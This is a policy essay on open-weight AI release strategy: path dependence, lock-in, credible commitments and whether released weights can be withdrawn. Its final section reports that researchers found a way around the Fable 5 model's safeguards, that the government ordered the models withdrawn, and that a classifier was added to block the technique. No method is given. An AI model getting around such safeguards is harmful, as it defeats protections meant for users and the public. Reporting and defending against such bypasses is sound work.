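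Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) draws a parallel with electric cars. High American tariffs keep Chinese cars out of the United States but have also raised prices for American buyers, while Chinese manufacturers now dominate markets elsewhere. The commentary also cites Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and Google's Android as open systems that became the basis of very profitable products. Jared Dunnmon, a former Pentagon AI official, made the Linux comparison in "The Real Threat of Chinese AI" (2025).

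Android is a better precedent than Linux for a national strategy. A student in Helsinki started Linux, but companies everywhere sell products based on it, and Finland has no obvious advantage over other countries as a result. Google gives away Android's basic software and earns money from the app store and search engine on most Android phones. Google's example suggests that a country profits from an open model mainly if its companies also control something that users need alongside it.

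According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), any company with servers can offer Chinese open models to its customers, and competition among these hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing. Amazon and Microsoft can therefore earn money from a model that Alibaba paid to train. Webster reports that Alibaba and Moonshot now seek a share of the revenue from outside hosts.

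Influence over what people read may be easier to gain than revenue. Chinese developers must follow Beijing's content rules, and Webster notes that their models come with some political discipline built into the weights. A foreign company that adopts such a model also adopts that discipline, at least until someone retrains the model.

### Beijing's reasons

Webster gives several reasons why Beijing has supported open releases. The releases have put Chinese technology into working systems around the world, and people who build on it may come to think better of China or buy its cloud services. A startup that publishes a good model attracts investors and staff. Chinese startups also have too few chips to serve many customers while training their next models, and open weights let users run the models on their own computers. Cheap and capable models also undercut American companies' high prices,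 which may please officials who resent American controls on chip exports.

The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) likens the Chinese companies to earlier American internet firms, which won users before they worried about charging them. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, stresses developing countries that lack advanced AI, where open models let China extend its own AI ecosystem. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) presents the shortage of computing power as a main motive for openness, and adds that Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware for an open model.

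Some of these motives could fade. If Chinese laboratories had enough chips to serve their models to the whole world, they would have less reason to let others do so. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that government support had played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models but saw no guarantee that it would continue. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving toward tiers, with basic models released freely, frontier models subject to a security review, and the most sensitive ones confined to domestic use. Beijing evidently wants foreigners to adopt Chinese models but has avoided promising to keep them available.

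### Arthur's two technologies

The theory behind the strategy comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), he asked what happens when two new technologies compete to replace an old one and each improves as more people adopt it. He recounts in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published a version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). He quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, as saying that the company launched the Java programming language on the basis of Arthur's ideas.

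In the model, adopters arrive one at a time in an unpredictable order, and each must choose one of the two technologies and keep it. The adopters belong to two equally large groups with different tastes. Suppose one technology is an open family of AI models and the other is a closed rival. Hospitals prefer the open family because they want to keep patients' data in-house, while retailers prefer the closed one because it takes less work to set up. Each earlier adopter of a family makes it worth 0.1 more to the next adopter, for instance by finding faults or writing software for it.

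| | Value of the open family | Value of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| To a hospital | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the open family | 6 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the rival |
| To a retailer | 6 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the open family | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the rival |

At first, every hospital chooses the open family and every retailer chooses the rival, so the lead drifts up and down at random. Suppose a chance run of hospitals brings the open family to 240 adopters while the rival has 200. The next retailer would get 6 + 24 = 30 from the open family and 10 + 20 = 30 from the rival, so a lead of 40 makes the two equal for retailers. Once the open family gains one more adopter, retailers choose it too. Every new adopter then adds to its lead, and the rival never recovers. A lead of more than 40 for the rival would win over the hospitals in the same way.

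In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the lead that decides the market equals the strength of a group's preference divided by the value each adopter adds. Here that is (10 − 6)/0.1 = 40 adopters. A smaller lead would be enough if preferences were weaker or each adopter added more value.

The model gives some support to the advice to start early. If the families start level, each has an even chance of winning. If a government pays for the open family's first 20 adopters, that family's chance rises to about three in four. Helping the loser later is much more expensive. Once the open family leads by 100 adopters, the rival must offer the next retailer a discount of more than 6, and the next hospital more than 14. Arthur describes subsidizing the losing technology as standing on a razor's edge, because small subsidies accomplish nothing and large ones can drive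 out the winner.

But a head start matters far less than popularity. If the two groups are equal, about 1,600 adopters arrive, on average, before either family's lead becomes decisive, so a country that is behind after the first hundred has plenty of time to catch up. If 55 of every 100 arrivals are hospitals, the open family wins more than 99 times in 100, usually after about 400 adoptions. A government that wanted the world to use its country's models would do better to make them slightly more attractive to everyone than to buy a few early customers.

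The better technology can lose even if nobody in the model makes a mistake, because no adopter has a reason to stick with the losing technology long enough to find out how good it could become. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, although economists dispute it.

Expectations can speed up the adoption of a standard. Arthur's basic model leaves them out because its adopters look only at past choices. But he suggested in 1983 that people choosing between standards also care what others will choose later, so a belief about which standard will win can come true even if there is little evidence for it. A government could therefore benefit from a believable promise before anyone has acted on it.

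### When a lead locks nobody in

The example depends on the 0.1 going only to the family that the earlier adopter chose. Suppose instead that the benefit comes from a shared interface for connecting models to other software. A billing tool written for the open family would also work with the rival, so each new adopter of either family would add 0.1 to both.

After 240 hospitals and retailers have adopted the open family and 200 the rival, both families are worth 44 more than at the start. A hospital gets 54 from the open family and 50 from the rival, while a retailer gets 50 from the open family and 54 from the rival. The gap is still 4, and it stays there however far one family pulls ahead, because the lead no longer affects anyone's choice. Both families improve with adoption, and neither locks anyone in. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) makes the general point that increasing returns are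 not enough to produce path dependence.

Most real cases lie in between. If half of each adopter's benefit spills over to the other family, the decisive lead doubles to 80, and if nine tenths does, the lead has to exceed 400. Arthur also noted that two technologies can share a market if their improvements run out. If each family stopped gaining after its first 30 adopters, the benefit would peak at 3, too little to outweigh a preference of 4.

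A good deal of the work people do with one open model is probably useful for others. Much of the software for running or fine-tuning one model family also works with other families. A hospital that wrote a set of medical questions to test Qwen can also use them to test Gemma. The tuned weights do not carry over, and neither do some of the tricks engineers learn for getting good answers out of a particular model.

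Arthur's adopters also choose only once, as a factory might when it buys a machine that will last twenty years. A company that uses AI models may choose again every few months, and each new choice gives the losing side another chance.

Not everyone who makes the strategic argument seems to believe in lock-in. According to Brookings, people around the world will adopt the best models whatever country they come from, unless trade barriers stop them. If so, the United States could win users back from China by releasing a better model, and lose them again a year later. That is a good reason to keep developing open models, but it doesn't support the idea that whoever leads in 2026 will set the standards for decades, and it makes committing early much less urgent.

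### How a policy gathers defenders

Even if users could change models easily, a government might find it hard to change its policy. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) examined whether politics meets the four conditions that Arthur thought produce increasing returns in technology.

The first condition is a large set-up cost. A ministry that has bought computers to run open models and written purchasing rules around them has already done much of the spending and work the policy requires, and would have to do it again under a new policy. The second is learning, which strengthens the policy as officials and contractors get better at working with what they have. The third is coordination. When agencies share tuned models and test results, an agency that leaves the arrangement loses access to the others' work. The last is expectations. A startup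 that expects the policy to survive will invest in it, and a politician who might otherwise have dropped the policy then has to justify doing so to the startup's employees.

Pierson thought these effects are often stronger in politics than in markets, because a bad law seldom has a competitor to replace it, whereas a badly run company loses customers to its rivals. Changing course also tends to cost money now and bring benefits later, often after the next election. Pierson recalls that in 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances because they would be some other politician's problem in 2010.

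Policies can also create the groups that defend them. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, gives the example of American Civil War veterans, who organised and demanded further improvements after Congress made their early pensions more generous. The hosting companies, chipmakers and startups behind the July letter look like the start of a similar lobby.

A policy can become hard to reverse because people have planned around it, even if nobody lobbies for it. Pierson compares Reagan's failure to restructure public pensions with Thatcher's success. Under American Social Security, current workers pay for current pensioners, so a switch to private savings would have made one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. Britain's earnings-related scheme had never matured because Labour and Conservative governments kept replacing each other's plans. Thatcher could therefore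 move people toward private pensions much more easily.

American support for open models looks more like the British pension scheme. That support is young and rests on recommendations, and few people have arranged decades of their lives around it. Its defenders are well organised, but their investments last only a few years, and many of them could also make money from closed models. A government that wanted to entrench openness would need to create longer commitments, for example by running tax offices and hospitals on open models under contracts that outlast a presidency.

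Feedback can also work against a policy. Pierson describes how American regulations of the early 1970s applied to companies in many industries at once, which led business leaders to recognise their common interest and form new lobbying organisations. A serious crime committed with an open model could lead victims, insurers and banks to organise in the same way. Pierson also allows that governments can sometimes move everyone to a new path by decree, as he thinks Britain did with the metric system, when switching itself is fairly easy and the main difficulty is getting people to do it together.

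In 1993, Pierson admitted that the evidence for lock-in consisted mostly of persuasive examples and nobody knew how common it was. His work makes it plausible that a policy of openness would become harder to reverse over time, but it gives no way to calculate how much harder.

### A promise that is hard to break

People who want governments to wait value the freedom to change policy in response to new facts. But a government that wants others to build on its country's models has a reason to give up some of that freedom.

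The classic explanation is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which showed that even a well-meaning and well-informed government can end up with a worse result by always doing what is best at the moment. One of its examples is patents. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will invent. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent and let everyone make the product. Inventors can foresee this, so many won't bother to invent if the government is free to cancel patents. Everyone does better if the government makes itself unable to cancel them.

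An open-model policy has the same problem. An Indonesian software company, for example, might have to spend 6 to build a product on an American family of open models. The product will bring in 10 if new releases keep coming, but only 2 if they stop and the model ages. The company should go ahead only if it thinks the releases are more likely than not to continue.

Once thousands of companies have built on the model family, though, Washington may be tempted to stop the releases, perhaps to keep the newest abilities from China. The developer may be tempted too, since users who depend on its models might pay for a closed successor. The company in Jakarta can see both temptations, and a vague statement of support for openness doesn't remove either of them.

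The Indonesian company need not worry about losing the version it has already downloaded. Only the next one is in doubt.

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, writing for the Manhattan Institute, think the United States is already losing users because of this doubt. They say a chief reason developers choose Chinese models is that American open releases are voluntary and one-off, so developers cannot plan around them. The leading American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose granting it on the condition that any laboratory that uses it releases capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. A laboratory that stopped releasing models would presumably lose its legal protection, so outsiders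 would have some reason to expect it to keep to the schedule.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes financial incentives instead. The government would announce performance and safety criteria and promise tens of billions of dollars, payable on delivery, to American developers whose open models met them. It would also favour open models when buying AI for agencies that need to customise or host their own. The advance commitment would help developers raise money before they have a product. It would do less to reassure foreign users, because a laboratory could collect payment for one model and keep the next one closed.

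China's experience is the best evidence that a formal promise is unnecessary. Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of usage on OpenRouter in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later, according to the Takshashila Institution, although no law required their developers to keep publishing them. Steady releases of good, cheap models seem to have reassured users enough. American laboratories could do the same without waiting for Congress, though they could also stop more easily than if the law required them to publish.

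### One dependency for another

Countries that would build on another country's open models have reason to be wary of this strategy. The Centre for Future Generations warns that a Europe that adopts Chinese open models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Europeans would escape the American companies that can close their accounts, but they would rely on Chinese laboratories for every improvement. An American family of open models would leave them in much the same position, with a friendlier supplier that might not stay friendly.

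European countries would find it hard to build their own leading models. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that Europe has 5 or 6% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75% for the United States, and that models from Mistral, the leading European developer, are six to twelve months behind the best American and Chinese ones. The EU's public bodies spend roughly €2 trillion a year on purchases, and the Centre proposes that governments use part of this to support several European developers. It would not require open models where closed ones are plainly better, but it wants contracts to include a way out of proprietary systems.

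Smaller states cannot spend on that scale, but they can insist on shared interfaces and keep their test questions and training data in a form that works with any model. In Arthur's terms, the 0.1 would then go to both families. This would protect them and deprive Washington or Beijing of much of the prize. The signatories of the July letter promise customers that open weights will keep them from becoming "locked into a single provider". If that promise holds for foreign customers too, they can leave the American ecosystem as easily as they joined it.

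The other objection is that a commitment that reassures users also binds the government after a disaster. Suppose that a binding promise brings a country 8 more units of benefit than a policy it can drop at will, and that being unable to stop further releases after a disaster would cause 80 units of harm. The promise is then worth making only if the chance of such a disaster is below one in ten. The 80 units include only harm from later releases, since dropping the policy would not recall the earlier ones.

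The government might break its promise after a disaster anyway. The Centre for Future Generations compares open models with nuclear power, where accidents changed public opinion and regulation for decades, and fears that one serious case of misuse could discredit openness altogether. Companies that had relied on that promise would then lose their investment when the public was least willing to compensate them.

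Despite the risk of misuse, Hedlin thinks American leadership on open models would make the world safer. American laboratories could develop safeguards that are harder to remove and spread them through their releases. The United States would also have more credibility in negotiations with China, because any limits on open models would bind both countries. This argument supports publishing good American models, but it fits badly with an unbreakable promise to keep publishing them, since a government that could not restrict American releases would have little to offer China.

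The Manhattan Institute's proposal avoids the worst of this by requiring a risk evaluation before each release, so a laboratory could withhold a dangerous model without breaking its commitment. But foreign users would then rely on the evaluators. If the criteria were vague, a government that wanted to end the releases for commercial or diplomatic reasons could arrange for the models to fail the evaluation.

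## The case that release policy remains reversible

A government that lets a company publish one model has not agreed to let it publish the next. Developers also decide separately for each model, as OpenAI's changes of course showed. People who think release policy stays reversible accept that copies of released models are permanent. But they think a government that permits releases now could restrict them in two years, and they expect it to choose better restrictions after seeing how people use the models.

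### Permit, watch and keep the power to restrict

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 14110, to work out a policy for powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) on 30 July. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future.

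In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the weights, promote openness, or leave releases alone while building its ability to respond. It chose the third option, with monitoring, partly because a ban would have cut off the evidence officials needed to judge whether a ban was justified.

NTIA's *Recommendations* divide monitoring into collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. To collect evidence, the government would test models, pay for outside research and, where it had the authority, compel audits. It would pay special attention to closed models because their current abilities are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later. For each risk, officials would keep an indicator, a threshold and a list of possible responses. For example, they might track the share of known software flaws that the best closed model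 can exploit, and decide beforehand what share would make them reconsider open release.

Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds and estimate the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. NTIA warned against judging models by size alone. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, was too small to meet the executive order's definition of a powerful model, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

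If a risk crossed its threshold and clearly outweighed the benefits, the government could require a licence before release, allow access only through hosted services, or order download sites not to host certain weights. NTIA mentioned export-control law as one possible source of authority but did not examine the legal question in detail. Courts might treat some weights as protected speech. The agency also thought restrictions would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones.

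The plan therefore assumed that danger would usually appear first in a closed model, that officials would recognise it, and that they would have the staff and legal power to act before an open model caught up. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet track many of the risks or deal with them well, and much of its advice was about developing the ability to do so.

### What became of the monitoring

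The plan relied on test results that Executive Order 14110 required developers to report, and on safety tests by the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than six months after NTIA published its report. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept testing models, including open ones from DeepSeek, so it still provides some of the evidence the plan relied on.

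The link between evidence and action has fared worse. The open-weight section of the 2025 AI Action Plan recommends five ways to encourage open models, but none sets a threshold at which officials would reconsider. Britain's AI Security Institute has come closer to one part of NTIA's plan by measuring the gap in hacking ability between closed and open models, roughly the lead time that NTIA wanted officials to track.

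The revocation supports the case for reversibility because it shows how easily a government can change its AI policy. But it also removed part of the monitoring that officials were supposed to use to decide when to change course. A government that permits open-weight releases now and plans to restrict them later needs monitoring that continues under a new president.

### The keyboard dispute

The other support for this view comes from economists who doubt that lock-in is as strong as Arthur's model of competing technologies suggests. They argue mostly from the history of the typewriter keyboard.

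*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent years rearranging the keys of his typewriter because the typebars, the metal arms that strike the paper, jammed when a typist hit certain keys in quick succession. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. By 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and inventors were finding ways to build typewriters without typebars. Some of these had a keyboard with DHIATENSOR in the home row, ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

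Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its first teachers used Remington's layout. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire typists for them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily unlearn a layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

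David concluded that competition had settled too early on "the wrong system". His evidence was the performance of a keyboard layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that typists who switched to it repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. In their 1996 *Reason* article, *Typing Errors*, they described how several libraries failed to find the Navy study before they got a copy from Dvorak International.

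The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard and gave 18 others more training on QWERTY. Speeds rose by 75% in the Dvorak group and 28% in the QWERTY group. But the experimenters measured the gains differently, comparing the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, and the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four. Averaging the early tests was enough by itself to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had conducted the experiment himself. Dvorak owned the patent and was the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies during the war.

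Strong ran a more careful trial in the mid-1950s for the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the federal government. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. Strong advised the government to train its typists further on the keyboard they already knew.

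### What later work supports

The Navy's ten-day figure has not held up, but Dvorak may still have a smaller advantage. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, points out that studies cited in the 1990 paper found Dvorak typists to be 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. In an ordinary competitive market, a keyboard with an advantage of that size should win unless something prevents it.

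If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5% faster, the typist recovers the lost time after 2,000 hours of typing, which is about a year in a typing pool or four years for someone who types two hours a day. Retraining could be worthwhile for a full-time typist, though Strong's trial suggests that spending the same hours on QWERTY would have been worthwhile too. An employer has less reason to pay for the retraining because, as David noted, the typist can take the skill to another job.

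Kay's later work also makes QWERTY look less like an accident. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* counts how often two neighbouring typebars would have struck in succession, risking a jam, in typing Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington. This would have happened about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 27 with Dvorak's layout, and once every 14 with alphabetical keys. QWERTY was an excellent solution to jamming, and people kept it after typewriters stopped jamming. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) also treat the layout as deliberate, and think earlier accounts neglected the competitive and intellectual property strategies behind it.

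Douglas Puffert, an economic historian, thinks each side is partly right. He cites an estimate by Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. He also observes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about who taught touch typing. But he accepts their main claim that switching would cost more than it gained.

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, objected to a common form of the critics' argument, that if a better keyboard were worth adopting, some firm would have adopted it by now. He called this circular because its premise, that markets correct their mistakes, is also its conclusion. He also asked why only people who suspect a mistake should bear the burden of proof.

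The dispute over the keyboard suggests that the survival of open release would not by itself prove lock-in. If American policy still favours open models in 2035, lobbyists may have locked it in, or it may be good enough that nobody thinks it worth changing. The keyboard is also a poor guide to how people would respond to a large mistake. Typists put up with a disadvantage of a few per cent, but a government facing serious and repeated harm would have much more to gain by changing course.

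### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), separated three situations that people often run together when they talk about lock-in.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists and would take some effort to change, but it does no harm. One example is a person who parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life. A government might likewise keep the first licence terms it chose for its own open models because agencies have grown used to them. Other terms would have worked equally well, so the government has no need to switch.

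In second-degree path dependence, people make the best choice they can with what they know and later learn that another would have been better, but changing is no longer worth the cost. Suppose a government permits open releases on good evidence, then discovers that they help fraudsters more than anyone expected. If future releases will do 40 units more harm than good, but stopping them would cost 60 units in enforcement, lawsuits and abandoned products, the government has reason to regret its policy but should still keep it.

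Third-degree path dependence is a real mistake, in which people either passed up a better option that they could have recognised at the time or fail to switch to one now that is worth the cost. If future releases would do 100 units of net harm and stopping them would still cost 60, a government that did nothing would be making this mistake. So would a developer that published a model after its own tests had shown that the model was too dangerous.

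The government could end its error with its next decision, even though the developer could not undo its own. The case for reversibility rests on this difference, since a country can change the policy that allowed a bad release even if it is stuck with the results.

Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree errors are rare because somebody can usually profit from fixing them. They imagine two towns competing for firms that benefit from having other firms nearby. The landowner in the town with more long-run potential can charge the first firms low rents and recover the money from later ones. If 100 firms are expected, that landowner can afford up to 2,090 in inducements and the other town's landowner only 1,450, so the better town should win. A company with a better AI model could likewise offer discounts until enough customers had switched.

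Market correction works when the people harmed by a bad choice are also the customers. It works much less well for misuse, because a fraud victim did not choose the fraudster's model and cannot prevent the fraud by switching to another. Even if the market moved everyone to the most useful open model, governments could still have a great deal of harm to deal with.

Even a costly arrangement that customers dislike can survive if the rules protect it. Puffert describes the small coal wagons that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. By one estimate, larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But mines and other businesses owned many of the old wagons, and the law made railways either carry them at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways stopped using them only after the government nationalised both the mines and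 the railways. A bad release policy may likewise fail to correct itself if the rules protect those with a stake in keeping it.

### Policies that create their own opponents

Political scientists long paid more attention to how policies gain defenders than to how they lose them. In *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, Jacobs and Weaver (2010) argued that negative feedback, in which a policy undermines itself, is probably very common too. They later described three ways this can happen. A policy can impose losses that organised groups did not expect, give ambitious politicians a loss to publicise to voters, who tend to mind losses more than they value gains, or last long enough for people to develop better alternatives.

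A bank that supported open models for their low cost might turn against them after having to reimburse customers for a wave of fraud committed with them. A candidate could campaign on the victims' stories. If developers and governments had by then built a good system for giving researchers controlled access to weights, a politician could propose ending public downloads without appearing to abandon science.

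Whether harm from open models led to a policy reversal would depend heavily on the kind of harm. If investigators traced a single attack to a particular open model, opponents of open release would have a specific incident, a victim and a company to blame. A slow rise in fraud across thousands of small cases might cost more in total without changing policy, since few victims would know which model the criminals had used.

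A restriction passed in anger could also fail to last. *Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) follows major American reforms after Congress passed them. The ones that stuck had broken up the old arrangements around a policy and given people reasons to invest in the new ones. Airline deregulation, for example, abolished the agency that controlled fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their networks around competition. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but left lawmakers able to add new ones, which they did. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) notes that Patashnik chose reforms that served the general public without powerful interest groups behind them.

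A limit on open weights would probably be a reform of that kind. It would protect people who would never know that they had avoided harm, and many of the companies that signed the July 2026 letter would oppose it. On Patashnik's account, a ban alone could erode through exemptions once news coverage faded. A law that also set up a permanent testing body, and made insurers or government buyers rely on its results, would have a better chance of lasting.

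There is evidence that policies survive without anyone fighting for them. *How long do policy changes matter*, a study of American state referendums, found no sign that policies create their own support. They tended to last because people stopped paying attention after the vote. By contrast, Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) summarises research in which laws generate organised constituencies that make them hard to reverse. Reversal is possible under either explanation, but both give an advantage to the policy already in place. A government that permits releases and plans to restrict them later is relying on the issue getting attention at the right moment.

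Ending open release would not require a political fight if open models stopped paying for themselves. A developer that could no longer attract investors or cloud customers with free weights would keep its next model closed, and the host companies and chipmakers that favored open release could not make it publish. Practice would then reverse, possibly very quickly, though government policy might go on encouraging open release for years after most developers had stopped.

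### The warning has to come first

Permitting releases first and restricting them later can only protect people from models that nobody has published yet. This approach therefore needs a warning before a dangerous model is released. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arise only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous ability.

In the earlier worked example, the result depends heavily on when the warning comes. A safe model yields 30 units of benefit if its developer publishes at once and 24 if the developer waits for tests. A dangerous model yields 30 units of benefit but does 100 units of harm. Suppose four safe models come before the first dangerous one, and the government permits every release until it gets a warning. The net benefit is 120 if the warning comes in time, 50 if it comes one release late, and −20 if it comes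 two releases late.

Waiting for accurate tests before every release would yield 96. If the worst outcome is being one release late, permitting first does better only if the warning arrives in time more than about two-thirds of the time. Less accurate tests would lower that threshold, because waiting would then also let some dangerous models through.

Openness makes some warnings harder to get. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* explains that American developers cannot tell when or how a foreign military is using the weights it has downloaded. The same is true of criminals. Officials must therefore rely heavily on tests of closed models, which help only if a closed model reaches the dangerous ability first and its developer lets officials test it.

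They would also have to move quickly. In the British measurements, open models were roughly four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. NTIA took nine months after the executive order to publish its report, which only recommended that the government start collecting evidence.

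## Whether released weights can be withdrawn and how long they matter

Hardly anyone in the debate over open weights thinks a government could withdraw a model after its release. But people disagree about how much that matters, because the model may be out of date within a year.

### Why the copies survive

Within days of a popular release, copies of the weights are on several download sites, hosting companies' servers, and private drives that may never be connected to the internet again. Even the largest models are easy to store. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary desktop hard drive. Someone who can't afford the hardware to run the model can keep a copy and wait for cheaper machines.

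Download sites will usually remove a file if a court or a copyright owner tells them to, but a peer-to-peer network has no operator who could take it down. BitTorrent, the best known, splits a file into small pieces, and everyone who downloads the pieces also passes them on to others. It needs no central server, and one complete copy is enough to make the file available again.

A site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, but any change to the weights produces a different hash. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and so does rounding them, which people routinely do to fit a model onto a smaller machine. Some developers publish only the differences between their modified model and the original, and users add these to a copy they already have. A filter that checks for the original file's hash misses both the modified models and the files of differences.

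The developer of an open-weight model can't push an update to copies people have already downloaded. Phone makers can fix a fault on millions of phones because each phone checks the maker's server and installs updates from it. A weights file is only a list of numbers, and the programs that load it are written by other people and work without an internet connection. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. A hospital probably will but a fraudster won't, so a voluntary recall mostly removes copies from the people least likely to misuse them.

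### Two takedowns

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole set, roughly 220 gigabytes, on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and to GitHub, where a programmer had posted a tool for downloading the files. GitHub removed the tool, but the BitTorrent copies kept circulating.

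In April, a group of university researchers released Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, as a set of differences from LLaMA's weights, to avoid distributing Meta's own weights. Anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could add the differences to it and get the full Vicuna model. In July, Meta stopped trying to restrict access and published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

The US State Department had tried something similar ten years earlier. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted the design files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Within days the department ordered the company to take down ten files, including the pistol's, while officials decided whether posting them broke arms export rules. The company complied. By its own count, people had already downloaded the Liberator files about 100,000 times in two days, and copies were on the file-sharing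 site The Pirate Bay.

Defense Distributed later sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let it repost the files while the case continued, partly because anything it posted in the meantime would stay online more or less forever. Seger and colleagues similarly cite permanence as a reason to wait before releasing AI models.

Both takedowns probably deterred some casual users, who are less likely to look for a file once it has been removed from the main sites, but nobody measured how many. Meta also had an advantage that most developers would lack, because it had never licensed LLaMA to the public. A company that has published a model under the Apache licence has no copyright claim against people who pass it on, so only a government could order a takedown. Even governments sometimes treat publication as final. China, for example, exempts technology that is already public from some of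 its controls.

A government can still make a released model harder to use. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For the largest models, one possible chokepoint is the few companies with enough hardware to host them. Controls on these companies would probably work only for a limited time. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the best models. An ability that needs a data centre in 2026 may therefore need only a gaming computer in 2027.

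### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

A developer can withdraw a hosted model in an evening. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Two days later, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

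Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day from unnamed sources. At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the call and less than five hours after the order.

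The order, issued under export-control powers, covered only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its older models kept running (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), so customers could fall back on those.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government then lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

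In between, Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and blocks suspicious ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Every Fable user got the classifier along with the model, whether they wanted it or not. Moonshot could not force a change like this on people who have downloaded Kimi.

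The episode is much better evidence that a government can withdraw a hosted model quickly than that the withdrawal made anyone safer. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several could also identify them, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's family of open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to what the report contained.

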